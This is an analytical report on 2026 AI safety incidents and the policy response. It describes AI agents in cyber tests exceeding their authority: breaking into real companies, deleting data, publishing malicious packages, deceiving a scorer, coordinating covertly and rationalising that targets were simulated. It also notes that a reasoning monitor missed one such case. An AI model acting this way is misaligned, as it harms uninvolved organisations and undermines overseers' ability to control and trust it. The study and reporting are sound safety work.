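OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes three break-ins, and the company found a fourth in August. In all four, Claude's task was to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner had left the connection open.

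| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software library; 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | Kept calling its surroundings a simulation, despite strong evidence |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
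| Internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided that it was on a copy of the whole internet; stopped when it realised its mistake |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

In July Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because Claude seemed to believe that its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs of a real network made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the rest of the transcript, were much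 more likely to recognise that the system was real.

Anthropic concluded that the models showed two kinds of misalignment, biased reasoning (reading evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on) and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Opus 4.7 responded better to correction, and went ahead with its attack much less often when researchers added hints that nobody had authorised it. The research model stopped partly by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

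Anthropic was assessing itself, but it had little to gain by replacing a mild explanation with a worse one. It found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between agents and no aim beyond the assigned task, so these cases were less serious than OpenAI's in those respects. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This offers limited reassurance, because few of those runs can have given a model the same opportunity. In a simulation that provided the opportunity, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time.

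The assessment also found that a monitoring system Anthropic tested, which looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that nothing was real, and the monitor accepted this reasoning. METR has agreed to investigate all four cases for at least eight weeks. It has permission to look beyond the period of the incidents, which is broader access than it had at OpenAI.

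Less is public about the other companies. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google had confirmed a similar failure.

On 4 August UK AISI reported that during one of its tests Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). UK AISI, a government body whose job is to find dangerous behaviour, had given the model internet access on purpose, so an accidental connection cannot explain this case. In October UK AISI described changes it had made to the security of its tests.

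### The UN panel applies its three conditions

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the Hugging Face attack, its first paper on a single subject. The panel defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if a system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

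The facts fit the conditions fairly well. OpenAI wanted the agents to attack test software through one flaw, but many of them worked on deceiving the scorer instead. They got past network restrictions and into two companies' systems without a person directing the steps. The environment let them communicate for days and reach the internet.

Whether this was a loss of control depends on how strictly one reads "reliably". People stopped the attack, but only after it had succeeded, and most of the agents had already stopped for an unknown reason. The incident does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report*, because there was a clear way to regain control.

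On its page for the *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel says it does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It says this uncertainty is no reason for reassurance, and warns that ending this attack does not show that people will keep control of more capable agents. The panel makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and outside scrutiny, as options for governments. It adds that these may not be enough for systems that can understand safeguards and plan around them.

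The brief also drew attention to the panel's independence. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. These links are a reason for fuller disclosure, but they matter less for the facts of the attack, because the panel took them from the two companies' disclosures and METR's investigation.

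### Poor security, or a product of training?

The UN panel offered two interpretations of the attack. The default is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents their own goals and make them willing to knowingly break safety rules and hide it.

OpenAI had been warned, which is strong evidence for the first reading. According to METR, on 26 June agents gained full administrator control of the same shared software, which they were already using to exchange messages. On 4 July they used it so heavily that it failed. OpenAI paused some tests, dealt with the flaw that had given the agents control, wiped the messages and approved new experiments on 7 July. A day later agents were sending messages again. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, also alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable.

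Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar called the Hugging Face attack more of a containment story than an attacker story. On this view, whether such incidents happen still depends on following ordinary, decades-old rules of computer security.

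Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, go further and deny that the system failed. They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of OpenAI giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing few rules. In their view, calling this misalignment shifts the blame from the company to the model, and existing liability law already gives governments grounds to act. They also object to reading motives into what agents write. When one agent found the message board, it wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Tucker and colleagues see this only as text that the training data and the situation made likely, not as evidence of what the agent intended.

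They are right that people can hold OpenAI responsible for this break-in without believing in a future catastrophe. But their explanation also supports much of the second reading. If agents given an impossible task tend to take harmful shortcuts, then training has produced that tendency, and the agents will carry it into other settings.

Other facts favour the second reading more directly. The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw. In their written reasoning, they acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but they joined in anyway. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of a good score, because the results would help the others. This is hard to explain if each agent was pursuing only its own reward, though one researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. Agents may also have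 treated messages from other agents as instructions.

Anthropic's simulations are stronger evidence because they measure agents' actions and don't rely on what agents say. Newer models in the same flawed environment caused severe harm less than half as often as Mythos 5. If weak security were the whole explanation, all the models should have behaved similarly. Sabin (2026) reported in *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* that researchers who spoke to Axios also doubted that better security alone would prevent a repeat.

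Both explanations could be right, since proper isolation would probably have prevented the attack and a better-behaved model might have too. If security was the main problem, such incidents should become rare once companies isolate their tests. If training was the main problem, similar behaviour should also appear in agents that can't be isolated because they need real access to do their jobs. UK AISI's August case gives some support to the training explanation, because the model had internet access by design. But that case happened in a cyber test, and Anthropic thinks its own models are unlikely to behave this way in ordinary use, where nobody has told them to carry out an attack.

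Better evidence could narrow the dispute. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to check whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether a developer's remedies deal with the cause. One way would be to save copies of a model at several stages of training, put each in the same leaky test and see whether rule-breaking increases. Anthropic has done something similar with biased reasoning. It found instances during training but no increase as training went on. More alignment training reduced the problem, but Anthropic could not identify a single root cause.

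A second experiment would give agents an easy way to report that a task is impossible, and reward them for using it. If nearly all of them used it, the impossible tasks would look like the main cause of the cheating, and the problem would be fairly easy to fix. If many still attacked other systems, that would be much more worrying. Outsiders may never be able to run such tests on the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it. METR could not question it.

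### UK AISI's hardest network

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which tested how much these two newer models could do against a network built to keep attackers out. The simulated network, called Zero Energy, belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute designed it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and hardened it according to good practice, and experts spent five months on it.

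Unlike most hacking exercises, Zero Energy had no flaw planted by its designers. A model had to discover a way in that the designers did not know about, and both Astra models did original security research to find one.

GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed runs, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Its median cost was $168, according to the institute's blog post on the test. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reported that the institute had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". No model had completed the institute's earlier, weakly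 defended network until April, when one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

The model succeeded in all twelve of its attacks on the Zero Energy network. If its true success rate there were below about 78%, the chance of twelve straight successes would be less than 5% (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so the true rate is probably higher than that. Twelve attacks on one network reveal little about how many other networks the model could break into.

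Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes three conditions that favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. The safeguards would apply to an ordinary user of the public product, but not to a thief who had stolen the model's weights. The lack of a security team probably matters more, because a real company might notice an intruder within five hours and cut it off, though this is less likely at night. The effect of the setup error is harder to judge without repeating the test.

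The National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The result is also relevant to the dispute over whether to act before the evidence is complete. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, and it strengthened its precautions on that basis. A model can reach that threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. UK AISI has since said that its test supports the Critical rating for both Astra models. In biology, by contrast, the first large trial had made the danger from novices look smaller than most experts expected.

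In September UK AISI had also found that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Government testers had therefore measured two of the UN panel's three conditions in the same model, the ability to attack and some tendency to do so without permission, though only in artificial settings. Companies and their customers can change the third condition, the environment, faster than the other two.

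### Weaknesses in encryption that the public cannot examine

Banks, websites and governments protect data with encryption that relies on mathematical problems too hard for any computer to solve in a useful time. A weakness in the mathematics is a shortcut to solving those problems. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

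The companies told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. On 2 December the National Security Agency referred to the discoveries as the government urged organisations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Post-quantum standards are designed to withstand future quantum computers, and they use different mathematics that does not share the weaknesses. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The statement does not mention that Anthropic and OpenAI had found new weaknesses, which the two companies confirmed three days later.

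Britain heard about the discovery from the United States. Its National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the finding was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat. Anthropic and OpenAI are nevertheless moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned.

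The companies did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that they are also restricting access to the research. According to Bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard that protects much of online finance.

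There is a good case for this secrecy, because the December findings concern working systems that will take years to replace, and a full account would show attackers how to break them. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a reduced version of a common cipher, but neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody at risk. Government cryptographers can also check a mathematical result for themselves, so Britain's confirmation is stronger evidence than an official endorsement of most company claims.

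Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, took the companies' statement as a strong sign that no collapse of encryption is imminent. That is a reasonable inference from what the companies and the two governments have said, but nobody else can test it. The statement also covers only immediate threats. If the weaknesses eventually make some encrypted data readable, an attacker could collect that data now and read it later.

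A central bank outside the small group that has seen the details now has to decide how much to spend and which systems to replace first without knowing which algorithms are weak. A legislator trying to judge how dangerous unreleased models are also lacks the necessary information. The companies pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research. If researchers in another country find the same shortcuts, they may not tell the US government first.

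## September to December 2026: what governments proposed and where they split

In the autumn of 2026, more governments said openly that people might lose control of AI, and they also disagreed more openly about what to do. In September, 21 countries and the European Commission signed a statement calling for mandatory testing of frontier models. Two days later, the United States told the UN Security Council that it opposed any new global structure to constrain AI. Britain, France and Japan did not sign the September statement but signed a similar one in November. The United States, China and India signed neither.

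### Twenty-one countries call for control

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the September statement. Støre had been calling leaders abroad after warnings from inside the AI industry. He said governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms companies had said they were losing control of their products, according to *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), from the Norwegian news agency NTB. Governments license arms makers, so they have a law they can use to stop one. Few countries have such a law for AI, and the companies whose models had broken into real systems that summer were all American, which helps to explain why Støre needed other countries. The European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, took a similar view and called that week for "pacing" the most advanced models, according to Euronews'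 *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026).

The official text of *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is dated 21 September. A Finnish press release from the same day, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), gives a total of 22 leaders from 20 countries, including two Finns and von der Leyen. By the next day the number of countries had risen to 21, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

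The leaders pointed to AI systems that had got round test safeguards and broken into real systems, and wrote that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control. They made three requests:

1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region can get expertise and trusted evaluations.
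3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The leaders asked companies for "mandatory" tests, but none of them promised to pass a law. A test is mandatory only if somebody can punish a company for skipping it. The European Commission can do that under the AI Act, and eight of the first 20 countries are EU members. For Kenya or Singapore, the first request is an appeal to foreign companies.

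The third request returns to an idea from the 2024 Seoul summit, where governments planned to agree on shared risk thresholds but later did not do so. If a tester found that a model had crossed the new institution's threshold for cyberattacks, the institution would call the states together. They would still have to decide what to do, and the leaders did not suggest any answers. During six months of negotiation, the length of task that the best models can complete would also roughly triple, at the rate METR measured in November. The meetings would be much more useful if states had agreed beforehand how to respond when a model crosses each threshold.

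The signatories range from Germany, Canada and Australia to South Africa, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Their leaders asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". That gap was India's main concern when it hosted the New Delhi summit, but at publication neither India nor any of the Security Council's five permanent members had signed. Both the United States and China supported the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which asked for much less.

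### Washington says no at the United Nations

In the General Assembly's annual debate, which opened that week, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. President Trump said his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, as quoted in Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

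On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Council deals with threats to international peace, and France, which called the meeting, argued that AI belonged there because it makes cyber, biological and chemical knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, wanted common rules within the UN and a global mechanism for governing AI. He said AI's abilities should develop no faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report by the state news agency Xinhua.

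Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on behalf of the United States that worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" and did not justify new international structures to hold it back (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, Associated Press). He thought each country should make its own rules and build up its own ability to understand and use the technology, according to *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı.

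Kratsios was arguing about who should govern AI. He did not deny the danger, and said the United States was taking steps to continue safely. There is a reasonable case for his position, because a global body could give rivals a say over American technology, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether a state is secretly breaking an agreement on AI training. But if every country regulates only what its own companies build, the rest of the world depends on American rules for most of the leading models. In September 2026 the main federal rules were in a framework that companies had joined voluntarily and the White House had not published. An Australian official could not look up what it required, even though Australia had been affected by an American model. Its prime minister disclosed on the day of the meeting that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

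Russia was close to the American position on one point. Its representative said that people must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on the controls and any international dialogue should be between governments and by consensus.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international cooperation that gives equal weight to development and security. China does not oppose international oversight as long as it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). China's public position is closer to France's than to that of the United States. But China gives up little by taking this position while the United States is blocking any such system, and China did not sign the September statement, whose signatories also wanted UN members to consider a new institution.

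Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, gave the strongest endorsement of the warnings from industry. He told the Council that the company heads were saying "it cannot be left to them to prevent disaster from befalling the world", and that governments could not ignore them "because they are right". He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and to seek a single set of global standards.

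### What the four guests asked for

The Council also heard from one scientist and three company heads. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, warned of catastrophic misuse, loss of control and the concentration of power. He called for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting them, independent assessment of models, and licensing for frontier AI. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition prevents them from slowing down. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," he said, as quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

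He is right that nothing physically prevents a company from slowing down, but one that does so alone may lose customers and researchers to a company that doesn't, and the danger may remain much the same. That is an argument for rules that apply to everyone, which a licence would provide.

Bengio's speech to the Security Council makes the panel's role harder to explain. In July he had declined to make recommendations, to keep the panel out of politics. Two months later he called for licensing in the speech, and was still introduced as the panel's co-chair. The panel has not endorsed licensing, but governments that dislike the idea now have an easier excuse to dismiss the panel's findings.

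Sam Altman of OpenAI said companies should not build a system unless they can provide strong evidence that it can be aligned, monitored and kept safe, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). This is close to the burden of proof that Bengio and 24 other scientists proposed in *Science* in 2024. A regulator that applied it strictly might stop some current work, since the UN panel found in July that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems were lacking. Altman did not ask for a licence, so it is unclear who would judge the evidence. He did say the biggest decisions should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", as quoted in Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), and he wanted common standards for measuring abilities and risks.

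Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Council that badly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", but his proposals were narrower than Bengio's. He suggested starting with agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also proposed that states develop ways to assess frontier models and verify one another's commitments, agree on common tests for misuse and loss of control, and set up a notification system for incidents that matter for global security.

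The proposed ban would be the easiest of these to agree on, partly because it would change little. The Biological Weapons Convention has prohibited states from developing such weapons since the 1970s, whatever tools they use. That treaty has no system for verifying compliance, and an AI ban without one would have the same weakness. The ban's main value would be to get rival governments used to negotiating about AI. Verification is a more useful proposal but a more difficult one, because a model's weights are easy to copy and a state could train another model in a data centre that inspectors never see.

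The fourth guest was Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked. He warned against basing decisions on fear, and said that science-fiction imagery and talk of AI as if it were human could frighten the public. He worried most about "asymmetry", meaning that a few companies or countries would have far more powerful AI than everyone else, or that attackers would have better tools than defenders. For this reason he wanted more open-source AI, which would also benefit his company because it hosts open models. He didn't oppose all regulation, and suggested making companies share full agent traces, the complete record of what an agent did. That would go further than many existing disclosure rules, and it would have let outsiders study the July attack without waiting for OpenAI to invite them.

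### Britain, France and Japan sign in Paris

On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting text went further than the Paris summit declaration of February 2025, which did not mention biological weapons or loss of control. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. It also lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

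The signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass harm, and the dangers of growing autonomy and misalignment, "including loss of control". They will publish their findings, except for sensitive details, in a standard format and keep them in a shared public repository. This could be useful quite soon, because testers in different countries now report results in ways that are hard to compare. In the summer, by contrast, officials in Washington reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports on models.

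The companies committed to disclosing their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to have ways of shutting down any model within their control, even during training or internal use. That covers cases like the July attack, in which the OpenAI agents were running in internal tests. But those agents had been exchanging messages for days before anyone intervened, and the ability to shut a model down helps only if someone notices that it is needed. The companies also can't shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded, though they did acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which means altering a model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

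Much of the wording allows companies to carry on as before. They promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a developer that gives outsiders little access today could say it already complies. They also promised strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but this has little effect in countries without such standards. The signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the text lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

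Britain, France and Japan signed the November text in Paris, but only five of September's first 20 countries did. Germany, Australia and South Africa were among those missing. The September leaders had wanted UN members to explore an international body with some role in verification, whereas the Paris signatories agreed only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help with reporting incidents. Britain and Japan may have found that easier to accept, but this explanation fits France poorly, since its foreign minister had asked the Security Council for a global mechanism in September.

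US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign. Google, Meta and China did not sign either.

### Britain's plan for the G20

Britain signed or helped to bring about two more texts that autumn. On 12 November it agreed with Norway to work more closely on AI security and international governance, among other subjects, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles on "responsible development", which followed a meeting that King Charles III had called in Scotland. Google had not signed in Paris. The Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, drafted the principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier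 model developers*. British officials have been collecting such promises from AI companies since 2023.

The G20 plan is more ambitious. The G20 includes all the major countries missing from the September statement, among them the United States, China and India, so an agreement there would cover nearly every leading developer. However, the G20 works by consensus, so any one of them could block the text. Kratsios rejected new global governance structures, and Miliband's best chance may be that he asked for something slightly different. Common tests that each country applied through its own agencies would not need a new structure, and American companies have asked for something of this kind. Washington might still reject the word "standards", since Trump's officials have instructions to argue abroad against regulation they consider burdensome.

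Britain also has a credibility problem, because ministers had still not introduced their promised AI bill by February 2026. Miliband told the Security Council that countries would get the full benefits of AI only with regulation in place, so a G20 partner could fairly ask why Britain had not legislated first.

### An incident deal and two kinds of export control

The United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents at about the time of the General Assembly, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The deal suggests that the United States objects more to global bodies than to agreements. Incidents are a sensible place for the two countries to begin. If an AI agent from one country breaks into a hospital or a military network in the other, the victims may assume that a government ordered the attack. A quick message saying that it was an accident could prevent retaliation,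 and neither side has to reveal how its models work. The deal does little for third countries, which will learn about such incidents only if one of the two tells them.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some connected with models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft covers running restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through research papers or open-source releases would be exempt, and later open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The ministry said that one of its aims was to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register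 exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The American directive of June, which took two Anthropic models offline, stopped foreigners from using models that stayed on Anthropic's own computers. China's draft would leave that kind of use alone and instead control the movement of the model itself. It therefore wouldn't prevent a foreign criminal from misusing a hosted chatbot, which can be done without importing the model. The draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable technology in China, although it could also slow the spread of models whose safeguards anyone with the weights can remove.

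### Bills in Congress and a lawsuit in California

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main frontier AI bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under Anthropic's draft, people who evaluate models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

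Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved after the directive it received in June. But the proposed standard would be extremely hard to meet, because tests of frontier models rarely prove that a catastrophe is coming. A company can act because it cannot rule out a danger, as OpenAI did with Astra. An official with the same doubt would have to persuade a judge that catastrophe was both likely enough and close, and would probably lose. The draft would in effect put the burden of proof on the government, although OpenAI's chief executive had told the Security Council a few weeks earlier that developers should carry it.

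Leaving evaluators unlicensed is easier to defend, because few people have the skills and a licensing scheme could shut out small research groups for years. The risk is that developers would shop around for a lenient evaluator, as companies have done with auditors and credit-rating agencies.

The draft would also override some state laws. The sponsors of three of those laws had just argued against this in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" and said much digital infrastructure was at risk if researchers could not reliably stop models from going rogue. Anthropic conceded that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

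Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want a pause, the strongest remedy before Congress. The argument for it is that safety research needs time to catch up, and Bengio's remark to the Security Council supports the view that companies could stop if they had to. But an American pause wouldn't stop developers in other countries, and Washington has rejected the sort of international structure that might hold them to the same terms. A pause also needs a condition for ending it. If that condition is proof that a model is safe, the pause might never end, because today's tests can't provide that proof. People who think the danger is grave may accept that, but those who think it is small would see a permanent loss of medical and scientific progress.

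California instead sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit of this kind doesn't have to wait for Congress, or for agreement about future catastrophes. It can also bring out evidence, because a court can order a company to hand over documents, whereas METR's investigators could see only what OpenAI agreed to show them. If the two sides settle early, though, the public may never see the documents.

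Liability gives companies a reason to be careful by making them pay for the harm they cause, but it is limited as a protection against extreme risk because that incentive stops growing once the harm is large enough to bankrupt them. The harm from the July attack was small enough for OpenAI to pay for. No company could pay for an engineered epidemic, and the company responsible would go bankrupt whether the epidemic killed ten thousand people or ten million.

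### What the companies themselves want

Some pressure for limits has come from inside the industry. Fortune (2026) reported that staff from several rival AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "pace" AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. They were particularly worried about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Employees have less to gain from such a statement than their employers do, and signing it could reduce their influence at work.

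Their employers later made proposals of their own. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They suggested setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. A limit on the wrong quantity could allow dangerous abilities to keep growing. Microsoft's call for compulsory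 government testing, also from December, avoids this problem by measuring those abilities directly.

All three companies have an interest in the outcome. They can afford tests and lawyers that a new competitor can't, and complying with one federal law would cost them less than complying with several state laws. OpenAI announced its plan two weeks after California sued it. These motives are a reason to check details such as who sets the limit and who verifies it, but a poor reason to reject the proposals outright, since a strict limit would bind the companies at the frontier first.

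### Where each remedy stands

By early December 2026, governments had enacted mostly the milder remedies. In the table, "enacted" means that a law binds developers, even if it takes effect later.

| Remedy | Enacted | Proposed or supported | Rejected or withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of safety practices | California, New York (from 2027), Illinois (from 2027); in the EU, reports to the AI Office under the Code | September and Paris signatories; Delangue, for full agent traces | Trump ended the federal reporting duty in January 2025 |
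| Incident reports | EU, California, New York (from 2027) | September and Paris signatories; Bengio, Altman, Amodei; a narrow US-China deal covers incidents | – |
| Mandatory testing before release | EU | September signatories; Microsoft | Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024; Trump's June 2026 order kept federal review voluntary |
| Licensing of frontier models | Nobody, though US officials controlled some releases in practice in summer 2026 | Bengio | Trump's June 2026 order disclaims it |
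| A pause | Nobody | Sanders and Casar; von der Leyen and some company staff support "pacing", which is milder | United States |
| An international body with power to verify | Nobody; the UN panel only gives scientific advice | September signatories, who want to explore it; France wants a global mechanism; China accepts oversight within the UN | United States; Russia wants controls set nationally |

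## How expert estimates of the risk have changed, 2023 to 2026

Licensing, a pause or an international inspectorate would be expensive, so the case for any of them depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. Since 2022, researchers have asked thousands of AI scientists, forecasters and policy specialists to estimate that likelihood. Their answers range from practically zero to 99%, and people who spend weeks debating the question mostly keep their original estimates. It is hard to tell whether experts as a group have become more worried, because few studies have asked the same people twice. All the surveys described here took place before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

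### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey, with answers from 2,778 people who had published AI research. One version of their main question asked how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

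Depending on how the survey worded the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports. Critics have pointed out that researchers who answer such a survey may differ from those who ignore it.

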